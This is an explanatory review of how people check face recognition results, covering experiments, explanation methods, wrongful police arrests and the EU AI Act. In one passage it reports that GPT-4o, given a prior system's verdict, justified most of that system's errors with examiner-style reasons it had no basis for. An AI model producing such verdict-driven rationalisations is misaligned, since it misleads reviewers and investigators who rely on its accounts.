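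The Italian police's SARI system searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage. The police sometimes tell officers to ignore the percentages. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, tested an imitation of the system on 180 untrained people. Participants studied a face for five seconds and then searched for it in a list of 50. They could click on any candidate to see it next to the original face. Each person did this ten times, and five of the lists did not contain the face.

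| Layout | Correct, all lists | Chose a wrong face when the right one was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Several faces in a grid | 67% | 28% |
| Four faces in a column | 56% | 41% |
| One face at a time | 57% | 40% |

Showing the candidates together in a grid worked best, perhaps because people could see that several looked equally similar. In eyewitness lineups, by contrast, showing faces one at a time usually reduces wrong choices, so rules developed for witnesses may not suit people who can look at the original photograph again.

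Similarity percentages had no significant effect on accuracy overall. The people who did worst saw one face at a time, with percentages they were supposed to ignore. They chose a wrong face in 52 percent of the lists that did not contain the right one, compared with 24 percent for people who saw no percentages. They also opened more side-by-side comparisons, which did not seem to help them.

Each combination of layout and instruction had only twenty participants, and the differences in how the instructions affected each layout were not statistically significant. Many of the faces were also computer-generated. Still, an agency that wants officers to ignore a number would be safer removing it from the screen, since an instruction to ignore it may not work.

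### Time pressure

An officer at a border may have less than a minute for each traveler. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of an aid that was 92.3 percent accurate, and then gave a final answer. Their average accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 percent. It rose most after the two-second views, when their first answers were least accurate and they changed them most often.

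Shorter viewing times did not significantly increase how many of the aid's wrong answers people accepted, but the aid made only two errors in each condition. When the aid was wrong, people's accuracy fell by 31 to 45 percent between their first and final answers.

Participants were most willing to change their answer when they had been guessing, which was reasonable because their surer answers were more often right. But even their "definite" answers were right only 74 percent of the time, far less often than the aid's. When the aid correctly contradicted a definite answer, participants changed it less than a third of the time. Hua and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people overruled some of the aid's answers even though it was right on every pair.

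### Judging first and seeing the answer second

If seeing the machine's answer early biases reviewers, they could record their own judgment first. Participants in the time-pressure experiment did this, and their final answers still scored 13 percentage points below the aid's. But that test was unusually harsh, because participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the aid's answer.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, kept the faces on the screen. In their main test of this remedy, 86 volunteers judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with an algorithm's answer visible from the start, and 40 in two steps. In the two-step version, they answered first and saw the algorithm's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They could then change their decision. The rates below follow from the published shares of each type of decision:

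| | Answer shown at once | Answer shown after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers overruled (w) | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Machine's errors caught (c) | 72% | 62% |
| Highest useful w | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| Team accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Machine alone | 92.5% | 92.5% |

In these experiments, the only group average that exceeded the machine's accuracy came when reviewers judged before seeing its answer. The difference was about 23 answers out of 3,440, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two ways of showing the answer.

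Judging first helped because volunteers overruled fewer of the machine's right answers. Unexpectedly, they also caught fewer of its errors. On about a quarter of the pairs that the machine got wrong, the volunteer made the same mistake, so the two agreed and nothing prompted a second look. A system that shows its answer only after the reviewer disagrees with it can't correct the errors they share.

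Two other experiments in the same paper let people choose when to get help. In one, 80 volunteers could ask for the algorithm's advice, and did so on about 27 percent of pairs. They followed it more often than advice that appeared automatically, but their overall accuracy did not change. In the other, 77 volunteers always saw the algorithm's verdict and could ask for its similarity percentage. They asked on 13 percent of pairs, apparently when they doubted the verdict, and did worse on those pairs than on the others.

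Whether the reviewer judges first may matter less than how accurate the reviewer is. In the four experiments below, the closer people came to the machine's accuracy when working alone, the better their results with its help compared with the machine's own:

| Participants | Alone | Machine | Together | Together minus machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 129 people, brief views, judged first | 65.3% | 92.3% | 78.9% | −13.4 |
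| 101 people, answer shown at once | 75.8% | 97.6% | 85.0% | −12.6 |
| 160 people, answer shown at once | 82.2% | 95.0% | 91.3% | −3.7 |
| 86 people, judged first | 88.3% | 92.5% | 93.2% | +0.7 |

The 88.3 percent in the last row is the accuracy of the volunteers' first judgments. This pattern resembles the proximal accuracy rule for averaging. The table is only suggestive because the experiments used different faces and participants, but it gives reason to doubt that a better procedure could turn a weak reviewer into a useful check on strong software.

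### What examiners might do differently

All the participants who saw a machine's verdict in these experiments were students or volunteers from the general public. Nobody has tested forensic examiners this way, so the results apply better to untrained reviewers than to court experts.

There is reason to expect examiners to do better, because they are more accurate alone, take far longer over each pair, and can answer that the images support neither conclusion. In the candidate-list test, they were also better at rejecting lookalikes. But examiners usually receive harder images, and a machine's answer may influence people more when the images are hard. Face memory also gave people no protection in the study by Curley and colleagues, which is another reason not to assume that expertise is enough.

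Having examiners judge the images before they see the similarity score would fit easily into the way they already work. Curley and colleagues recommend linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner describes the questioned image before seeing the suspect's photograph and then records any later change of mind. A laboratory could also withhold the similarity score until the examiner has written down an opinion. Case managers who already keep the submitter's suspicions from the examiner could do this.

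Even if this did not improve the final decision, the laboratory would have an independent rating to average with the machine's score. It could also send cases where the two disagreed to a second examiner who had seen neither answer.

The laboratory would also learn how often its examiners change their minds, but not whether they were right to do so, since the truth in casework is usually unknown. To estimate c and w, it would have to slip test pairs with known answers into the normal workload, including some that the machine gets wrong. If the software were 99.9 percent accurate on those images, the laboratory would need about 100,000 ordinary pairs to find 100 errors, so it would have to search for errors deliberately or invent wrong answers, as the researchers did.

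## Whether explanations improve the joint decision

A reviewer who sees only the word "match" cannot tell whether the software matched two faces or two similar shadows. Similarity percentages did little to help volunteers notice errors, so an agency might want software that shows which parts of the faces produced its answer. The agency might also require reviewers to give reasons, for instance by having them name a visible difference before they overrule the software. Either change could raise or lower joint accuracy.

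### Heatmaps for two faces

A saliency map is a colored overlay that marks the parts of an image that most influenced a result. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) specifies that the map for a pair of faces should mark the regions the model treats as similar if the system reports a match, and the regions it treats as dissimilar if the system reports a non-match.

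A method called CorrRISE makes such maps by hiding parts of the faces and measuring the change in the similarity score. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, describe the version they ran:

1. Cover parts of the photographs with ten black squares, each 30 pixels wide.
2. Run the network again and record the new score.
3. Repeat with 500 random arrangements of squares.
4. For each pixel, calculate the correlation between its being visible and the score.

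Suppose A and B score 0.75 on average when the tip of the nose is visible and 0.55 when a square hides it. Visibility correlates positively with the score, so the map marks the tip of the nose as similar. If hiding a region raises the score, the map marks that region as dissimilar.

The masks can distort the result. Zhang and Günther point out that black squares add sharp edges, which a network may treat as features. Blurring a region avoids adding edges but may not remove the information, because modern networks perform well on blurred images.

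Class activation maps use values from inside the network instead. A late layer holds a coarse grid of values, often seven by seven, which the software enlarges to the size of the photograph. Enlarging the grid this way assumes that each cell depends only on the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther found that in deeper face recognition networks, cells at the top of the grid depended on the center of the face. A reviewer could therefore see a brightly colored forehead when the network had mostly used the eyes and nose.

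Researchers check maps with two tests. In the deletion test, software removes regions from the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records how fast the score falls. In the insertion test, it starts with the regions hidden and reveals them in the same order. Each test's result is the area under the score curve. A good map has a low deletion result and a high insertion result. Suppose the score for A and B falls from 0.96 to 0.30, 0.10, 0 and 0 as the software removes a quarter of the face at a time, for an area of 0.22. With a poor map, the score might fall to 0.80, 0.55, 0.25 and 0, for an area of 0.52.

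Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, ran both tests on same-person pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used collection of photographs. All three maps below explain the same network, ArcFace:

| Map | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.11 |
| xSSAB, which traces the score back through the network | 0.660 | 0.481 | 0.52 |
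| xFace, which hides parts of the face | 0.787 | 0.282 | 61 |

The xSSAB map is clearly better than chance on the deletion test but no better than chance on the other, so a developer who reported only the deletion result would make the map look better than it is. xFace does well on both tests but needs 2,260 runs of the network for each map.

Even a perfect result would show only that the map highlights the regions that most affect the score. When two strangers look alike, an accurate map of the false match would highlight features that really are similar. Ozturk and colleagues cite several studies in which maps for right and wrong predictions looked much the same.

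### Networks that compare small patches

Instead of explaining an opaque network afterwards, Ozturk and colleagues built one whose score is a sum of smaller scores. It divides a face image of 112 by 112 pixels into overlapping patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and averages the lists. With two patches per face, the main part of the similarity calculation is:

(a₁ + a₂) · (b₁ + b₂) = a₁·b₁ + a₁·b₂ + a₂·b₁ + a₂·b₂

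Each product on the right is the contribution of one patch from A and one from B. The network divides the total by the lengths of the two combined lists. With 33 patches per face, there are 1,089 contributions, which add up exactly to the score. The map therefore requires no masks or guesswork about which regions mattered. It also did better than xFace on both tests, with 0.822 for insertion and 0.199 for deletion. However, the two maps explain different networks, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

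The researchers also trained a stricter version that compares each patch only with the patch at the same position in the other photograph. The table gives average accuracy on seven collections of face pairs, with ranges where they tried several settings:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArcFace, whole face | 95.09% |
| Patches of 56 × 56 pixels, any position | 95.46–95.69% |
| Patches of 28 × 28 pixels, any position | 94.99–95.20% |
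| Patches of 56 × 56 pixels, same position only | 95.18% |
| Patches of 28 × 28 pixels, same position only | 93.12% |
| BagNet, an earlier patch design | 91.06–92.75% |

A network can therefore show where its score comes from without losing accuracy. The gain of up to 0.6 percentage points is less certain, because about two-thirds of it comes from a single collection in which people's facial hair changes between photographs.

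However, an examiner would find many of these reasons strange. When both photographs showed the same person, a small patch's best match was at the same position in the other photograph only 20 to 50 percent of the time, and least often when the pose differed. The network might, for example, have matched part of a cheek with part of a chin. Restricting comparisons to the same position, much as examiners compare the same feature, reduced accuracy by about two percentage points with small patches and 0.3 to 0.5 points with large ones. The restricted version also used separate networks for different positions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that making a machine's reasons more like an examiner's can reduce accuracy, especially when the reasons have to be detailed.

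The calculation within each patch also remains opaque. An examiner can see that two patches around the left eye added a lot to the score, but not whether the eyelid, the eyebrow or the lighting was responsible.

### Accounts in words

*Found in Translation* (Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) describes a method whose explanations are closer to an examiner's feature list. The software removes a named region from both photographs and measures the change in the score. If the score for A and B fell from 0.96 to 0.85 without the nose, the nose would have contributed 0.11. A language model then turns the figures into sentences. Each sentence is based on a measurement of the network, though it doesn't identify which property of the region mattered.

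Other systems write about faces using vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. They don't measure anything inside the network that made the match. In *VerLM*, Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge face pairs and explain its answers. To create examples for it to imitate, they had one of Meta's Llama models describe each face separately. They then gave Llama the two descriptions and the correct answer, and asked it to explain that answer.

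VerLM learned from explanations that Llama wrote after it was given the result. Human annotators checked these explanations, but the explanations did not record how any network had compared the faces. One describes two photographs of a woman and mentions a minor difference in "the level of detail regarding facial hair". To compare VerLM with other designs, Hannan and colleagues measured how closely its explanations resembled Llama's in wording and meaning. A model can do well on that measure by learning what explanations of matches usually sound like.

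Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, show how strongly a verdict can shape the account. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long overtaken, about 200 pairs that a face recognition network called AdaFace had already judged. One prompt gave AdaFace's score and verdict and asked why the verdict was right. Another gave the score without naming AdaFace, and a third simply asked whether the images showed the same person. The table shows how often GPT-4o reached the correct answer:

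| AdaFace's result | Score and verdict in prompt | Score in prompt | Neither in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Missed match | 10 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct match | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct non-match | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-4o could judge every pair correctly, yet it defended most of AdaFace's errors when the prompt asked it to. For one false match, it cited the spacing of the eyes as evidence for the match when it was given AdaFace's score and verdict, and as evidence against the match when it saw the same photographs without them. Both explanations used the vocabulary of an examiner's report, but neither could describe AdaFace's calculations because GPT-4o had no access to them.

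Sony and colleagues conclude that such models are valuable for explaining face recognition after the fact. Their results better support using the models as a second opinion, with the first verdict hidden, but this support is also limited. The perfect scores came from a public collection that GPT-4o may have seen in training, and some of AdaFace's errors occurred because the software had cropped the wrong face. On a larger set of other images, averaging GPT-4o's scores with AdaFace's did not improve accuracy.

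Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, tested whether written reasons help another model decide. Two vision-language models scored each of 200,000 pairs and justified their scores, and a third model made the final judgment. When the third model received only the scores, the best combination had an equal error rate of 1.17 percent. When it also received the justifications, the best rate was 1.22 percent. When it received the photographs as well as the scores, adding the justifications lowered the best rate from 1.08 to 1.06 percent. At a stricter threshold that allowed one false match in 1,000, that last combination missed slightly more matches with the justifications than without them.

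The justifications helped in some crowded photographs, where they revealed that a model had compared the wrong person. They were much less useful for lookalikes. Gemma, one of the models, gave two different people a similarity score of 0.92 and described their eyes, noses and mouths as "nearly identical". Estrada-Real and colleagues judged that description specific and grounded in the images. A reviewer who checked it against the photographs might well have agreed with every line and accepted the false match.

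### What people do with explanations

Explanations improve joint accuracy only if people make better decisions with them, and these papers mostly did not measure that. The papers by Ozturk and colleagues, Sony and colleagues, and Estrada-Real and colleagues did not test any human users. Doh and colleagues surveyed 61 people, of whom 78 percent preferred named facial regions to a standard heatmap. About three-quarters found the explanations clear, but the survey did not test whether the explanations helped them judge more pairs correctly. One person who preferred the heatmap saw no point in translating the AI's methods into human terms if the translation was less accurate.

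Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy on a related task in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*. They asked 1,560 people to tell photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones. Participants were right about 56 percent of the time without help, and no more often when they saw a heatmap alone. Seeing only the AI's decision raised their accuracy to 59 percent, or 61 percent with a better AI. When they saw both the decision and the heatmap, their accuracy was about 56 percent, the same as without help.

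People agreed with the AI more often when a heatmap accompanied its decision. This increase in agreement was harmful because the two AI systems were right only about 50 and 60 percent of the time. With more accurate systems, it could have improved the results. The heatmaps, which were class activation maps, may also have marked the wrong regions.

A later experiment, *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026), tested 381 UK residents on deepfake images and found that visual explanations made them more accurate. The explanations also raised trust but did not help people judge when to rely on the AI. Participants often accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice.

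Neither experiment involved comparing two images. Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested a closer equivalent to face comparison in *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*. They studied software that helps human trafficking investigators identify a hotel room by finding similar photographs. Some participants could open a heatmap showing which parts of two rooms the software had rated as similar. The heatmaps had no effect on accuracy or confidence.

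The analysis covered only 45 people, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also left out seven people who had access to the heatmaps but never opened them, so the two groups were no longer strictly random. Participants who knew more about how image search works did better, although they used the heatmaps less.

One of the hotel examples shows how a heatmap could help a user spot an error. The software had matched two rooms because of the decorative strips of cloth across the beds. A user who looked closely at the highlighted area could see that the stripes were different, as were the lamps outside that area. A face reviewer could likewise check the highlighted features first and then look for differences elsewhere. But the map would be less helpful if the reviewer concluded from it that the rest of the face did not matter.

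Research on other decisions is just as mixed. Kokje and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations improved performance, some that found no effect, and others in which people relied more on wrong advice. Boyd and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. An agency therefore has no good reason to assume that explanations will make its reviewers more accurate, and should test reviewers with explanations on pairs that the software gets wrong.

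### Requiring reasons from the reviewer

Requiring reviewers to give reasons could affect both c, the share of the machine's errors that they catch, and w, the share of its right answers that they overrule. The effect probably depends on which decision requires a reason. If reviewers must give reasons only when they overrule the machine, accepting its answer becomes the easier option, and both c and w are likely to fall. Both are likely to rise if reasons are required only for accepting.

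Suppose a machine is right on 950 of 1,000 pairs. The first row below uses the rates from the experiment with 160 Americans by Carragher and colleagues, and the other two use invented rates:

| Rule | c | w | Joint accuracy | Machine errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 56% | 7% | 91% | 22 |
| Reason needed to overrule | 40% | 3% | 94% | 30 |
| Reason needed to accept | 70% | 10% | 89% | 15 |

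Requiring a reason to overrule gives the highest joint accuracy in this example but leaves the most machine errors uncorrected. With a machine this accurate, a fall of one percentage point in w offsets a fall of up to 19 points in c. An agency that mainly fears false matches might still prefer the last rule, at least for pairs that the machine calls a match.

Having to write a reason might improve a reviewer's judgment as well as make one answer harder to give, but these figures include only the second effect. A reviewer who has to name a difference may look at the ears, find them alike and withdraw a mistaken objection. Another who has to justify a match may notice that the features supporting it are all common. Rating features made untrained people somewhat better at recognizing same-person pairs, which gives this argument some support, although they weren't shown a machine's answer.

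The duty could also suppress correct objections. Some reviewers say they decide by gut feeling, and a super-recognizer may be sure that two faces differ without being able to say how. If such a person has to name a difference or accept the match, the agency loses evidence that an independent rating would have recorded. The loss would be largest for people whose accuracy depends least on comparing features one by one.

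Reviewers might also meet the requirement without thinking any harder. If the software supplies written reasons, they can copy them, and the file will then contain two matching sets that both come from the machine. To prevent this, an agency could collect the reviewer's reasons before showing the machine's.

Boyd and colleagues required everyone in their study to mark the parts of each image that led to their decision. People spent about as long on their wrong answers as on their right ones and marked areas of about the same size. Even when the AI was right 90 percent of the time, participants who didn't know its accuracy scored only 63 percent. Requiring people to mark their reasons therefore does not guarantee that they use good advice well. But because everyone had to do it, we can't tell from this study whether it helped or hurt their performance.

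### The missing experiment

None of the face studies described here varied whether people had to give reasons while measuring their accuracy together with a machine. An experiment that did so could randomly assign reviewers to six groups:

| Machine shows | Reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Nothing |
| Verdict | A visible reason before overruling |
| Verdict | A visible reason for every decision |
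| Verdict | A note of similar length on image quality |
| Verdict and explanation | Nothing |
| Verdict and explanation | A visible reason for every decision |

The group that writes about image quality controls for the fact that any writing slows people down. If its members did as well as those who gave reasons for every decision, the extra time would be the likely cause of any improvement. The explanation should be a map that has passed the insertion and deletion tests. Another group could see maps made for other pairs of faces, to check whether people benefit from a map's content or would react the same way to any colored overlay.

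The two-step procedure that Kokje and colleagues used would be a good starting point for a study. Participants would rate each pair on their own, then see the machine's verdict with both faces still on the screen. The researchers could compare each group's final decisions with the machine's own decisions and with a simple average of the independent ratings and the machine's scores. Reviewers who check search results at work should be the main participants. Facial examiners and super-recognizers should form separate groups, since a duty to give reasons may help one group and hinder the other.

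The machine's errors should come from current software and include matches between lookalikes as well as obvious failures, such as a match with the wrong person in a crowd. The main results would be c, w and joint accuracy, with false matches and missed matches counted separately. The researchers should also record confident errors and how long each decision took.

An experiment would need about 390 judgments per group on pairs the machine gets wrong to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in c from 50 to 60 percent. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in w from 7 to 5 percent, it would need about 2,200 judgments per group on pairs the machine gets right. Sixty reviewers per group could provide both by judging 44 pairs each, including seven the machine gets wrong. The machine would then be right only 84 percent of the time, so reviewers might trust it less than they trust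 real software. Keeping its accuracy at 95 percent would require 140 pairs per reviewer. Either design would need somewhat more reviewers in practice, because judgments by the same person, or of the same pair, are not fully independent.

The written reasons would allow a second test. Other examiners could receive the photographs and the first reviewer's decision, with the reasons attached in half of the cases, and try to identify the wrong decisions. If they found more errors with the reasons than without them, an agency could have grounds to require reasons even if writing them did not improve the first reviewer's accuracy.

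## How police use face search and human review

Many police departments treat a face search result as a lead. It can give investigators a name to look into, but it can't justify an arrest by itself. How well this protects innocent people depends on what officers do once they have the name.

### From a phone photo to an arrest

One of the best-documented failures is the case of Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. He sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and this account comes from its *First Amended Complaint* (2026). A complaint contains one side's allegations, not a court's findings. This one quotes police notes and the warrant application directly, but it relies on Dillon's memory of a phone call. It also labels many claims about the search as beliefs his lawyers have not yet established.

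On the night of November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next morning, an officer apparently used a phone to photograph a computer screen showing the security footage. In the photos, the man's face is blurry, partly in shadow and at an angle to the camera. The restaurant's manager later told the lead investigator that the man was a regular customer.

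The investigator found no suspect in booking photographs or the sex offender registry, so he sent pictures of the man to nearby agencies. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search and emailed him the result on December 15. In his notes, the investigator described it as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant did not check the quality of the images or mention how many other candidates the software had returned.

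The investigator also compared the faces himself. He phoned Dillon that afternoon and, as Dillon remembers it, said he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon answered that he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, had only ever driven past the exit for Jacksonville Beach, and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. According to the ACLU, the investigator left this call out of the case file.

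On January 10, 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant manager, who wrote that she was 100 percent sure the man was Dillon. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. Two days later, an analyst found that license plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county around the date of the incident.

The investigator applied for an arrest warrant on July 31, after six months without any recorded work on the case. The application cited the "93% match" and the manager's choice. The ACLU alleges that it left out the phone call, the plate search, the poor quality of the images, and the conflict between the suspect being a "regular customer" and Dillon living 300 miles away. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Dillon spent a night in jail after a deputy arrested him at his home on August 26. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October.

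The plate search was weak evidence of innocence, since Dillon could have traveled in another vehicle or avoided the readers. The evidence about the regular customer was much stronger, and the police could have followed up on it. The man had apparently ordered online or through an app, which might have left a name or a payment record, and footage from his earlier visits might have shown his face more clearly. Dillon's lawyers believe the police never asked for the order records or the earlier footage.

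### Compared with forensic practice

People did check the software's answer in Dillon's case. An officer compared the faces, and a witness picked out the same man. But these checks had little in common with the protocols that forensic examiners follow:

| Step | Forensic guidance | Dillon's case, as the ACLU alleges it |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Decide first whether the image shows enough to compare | The sergeant searched with photos of a screen without assessing them |
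| Context | Keep details of the case from the examiner | The investigator compared the faces knowing the case and the score |
| Comparison | Describe the features one by one | The investigator never checked the footage for Dillon's scar |
| Search record | Note the number of candidates and the rank of the one compared | The investigator received a name and a score |
| Verification | Have a second examiner check an opinion meant for court | No colleague or supervisor reviewed the match |

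It is unclear whether a written comparison would have prevented the arrest. Scars are on the standard feature list, so an examiner following it would have looked for one in both images. But the face was blurry and shadowed, so the examiner might have had to record "not visible". The South African tests also showed that using the list on security camera images can lead to false matches. The first step would probably have helped most, because an examiner who rejected the phone photos would have asked for the original video.

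Another case shows how little a record of human review can contain. In a letter about the arrest of Kimberlee Williams, the ACLU (2026) quotes a memo that a bank's fraud investigator sent to a detective in Maryland. According to the memo, face recognition software suggested Williams, and comparing arrest photos with stills from the bank's camera "resulted in the identification of Williams". This passage names no facial features, so a reader cannot tell what the investigator saw, or whether he would have seen it without the software's suggestion.

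### Why a search makes review harder

If the culprit isn't in the database, the top candidates in a face search are the innocent people who look most like the culprit. One database that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office can search held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and Florida driver's license photos. With so many faces, even the wrong candidates can look very much like the person in the footage. Passport officers who reviewed such lists gave wrong answers about half the time in the experiment by White and colleagues.

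Like an examiner's +3, a match also means less when more of the cases involve the wrong person, which here depends on how often the culprit is in the database. Suppose the software returns one candidate per search and always finds the culprit if there is a photograph to find. A reviewer accepts 90 percent of true candidates and 10 percent of lookalikes. These are the results of 1,000 searches:

| Culprit is in the database | Culprits accepted | Lookalikes accepted | Accepted candidates who are the culprit |
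|---|---|---|---|
| In half of searches | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| In a tenth of searches | 90 | 90 | 50% |

An agency usually can't tell which row is closer to its own work, because it rarely learns who the culprit was in the cases it fails to solve. A database of mugshots will miss most people the police have never arrested. Adding driver's licenses brings in more culprits, but also millions of potential lookalikes.

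A longer candidate list gives the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. If the culprit is not on the list and the reviewer has an independent 10 percent chance of accepting each of ten lookalikes, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

A high similarity score does not solve this problem, because a close lookalike can also score high. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's system flagged a gambler named Jason Killinger as a "100 percent match" for another man. A police officer then arrested Killinger, Futurism reports.

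### A lineup built from a search

After a search, police often show a witness the candidate's photograph among "fillers", photographs of other people who resemble the candidate. The ACLU argues that this isn't an independent check on the search. The software chose the candidate for resembling the culprit, so an innocent candidate will usually look more like the culprit than the fillers do. A witness who picks the best likeness will then repeat the software's mistake.

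As an invented example, suppose that witnesses pick the culprit from a lineup 60 percent of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10 percent of the time. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty, so it raises a 50 percent chance of guilt to 86 percent. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 40 percent of the time, a pick is only 1.5 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it raises the chance of guilt from 50 percent to 60 percent.

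The ACLU counts fifteen publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face search matches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. These cases show that a second human judgment can fail repeatedly in the same way. They do not show how often searches or lineups go wrong, because nobody has counted the searches that led to correct arrests, and other wrongful arrests may never have become public.

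Two of the later cases also come from Jacksonville. Blavity reports that Jalil Richardson of North Carolina spent nearly three months in jail over the sale of a stolen car, and the ACLU reports that his case also involved a lineup. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the arrest of a supermarket assistant manager, whom Payne calls Nick, on a false charge of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online. Her account comes from a newsroom's investigation rather than a lawsuit, and she too blames lax investigation as well as the misuse of face recognition.

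### The limits of lead-only policies

Jacksonville Beach had a written policy when its officers investigated Dillon. It described face search results as "strictly investigative leads" and told officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination", not solely on the results. But according to the ACLU, it did not explain how to make that determination, what evidence would count as independent, or who should review the case before an officer applied for a warrant. An officer could have believed the lineup satisfied the policy.

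One argument for giving a person the final decision is that the person can be held responsible for it. In Dillon's case, the sergeant, the investigator, the prosecutors and the judge all had a part in the arrest, and officials placed the responsibility elsewhere. Jacksonville Beach police said that going ahead with a warrant was "solely" the prosecutors' decision. The sheriff whose sergeant ran the search said he would probably throw out anyone who offered him a face recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the Florida database, said the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to rely on a search result alone.

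Detroit has a stricter rule. Its police no longer make arrests based solely on a face search, or on a photo lineup that came from one, according to an Associated Press story carried by Michigan Public (2025). The ACLU reports that Indiana also prohibits arrests based only on a match followed by a lineup. Under these rules, the match and the manager's choice would not have been enough to arrest Dillon. Investigators would also have needed evidence that does not depend on the suspect's resemblance to the culprit, such as a payment record or a phone's location.

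### The Kentucky ruling

In early November 2026, U.S. District Judge S. Chad Meredith in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report.

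This does not mean that the detective made such an arrest, because judges generally assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case. The detective denies wrongdoing and can still contest the facts. Meredith also refused, at this stage, to give him qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Other courts may find the reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow a district judge's decision.

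Osorio alleges in his complaint that his local police department also treated matches only as leads. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. If other judges take the same view, officers will have a strong reason to disclose how they got from a search result to a name, though they would not necessarily have to describe any facial features.

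NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers, made a similar argument in the Ohio case State v. Tolbert. Its brief defended the suppression of evidence on the grounds that a detective's warrant application had omitted material facts and presented an inference as a fact.

In a Detroit lawsuit, by contrast, a federal judge ruled in 2025 against Porcha Woodruff, whom police had arrested for a carjacking after a face search and a lineup in which the victim picked her. The lineup may help explain the different outcome, although the two cases also differed in other ways. If it does, police can strengthen their legal position with a lineup even when it adds little evidence.

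### Two reviewers under the EU AI Act

Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, an organization may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification means identifying people from a distance by comparing them with a database. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks of a claimed identity, such as those at passport gates.

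Under a broad exception, the two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore exempt the agencies whose mistakes can lead to arrest or deportation. The act set August 2, 2026 as the rule's start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2, 2027.

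A second reviewer can help a great deal if the two make different mistakes. In the earlier example with the culprit in the database in a tenth of searches, one reviewer accepted 90 culprits and 90 lookalikes. A second, equally skilled reviewer then checks the accepted candidates:

| Second reviewer | Culprits both accept | Lookalikes both accept | Accepted candidates who are the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
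| Makes unrelated errors | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Repeats half of the first reviewer's false matches | 81 | 45 | 64% |
| Always agrees with the first reviewer | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The act requires the two people to verify the identification separately, which should make the case in the last row less likely. But they do not have to judge the faces before seeing the software's result, and the same close lookalike may fool them both. They do not have to give written reasons either, and the act's preamble suggests that an automatic log of the two verifications could be enough.

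The American and European rules leave different gaps:

| Rule | Tested skill | Independence from the machine's answer | Recorded reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacksonville Beach policy | No | Asks for the agency's own determination, but not for a judgment made without the result | No |
| Detroit's limits on arrests | No | Yes, for the evidence behind an arrest | No |
| Kentucky ruling | No | Requires some corroboration | Favors a full account in the warrant application |
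| Article 14(5) | Competence and training, but no set test | Two separate checks, but both people may see the answer first | No |

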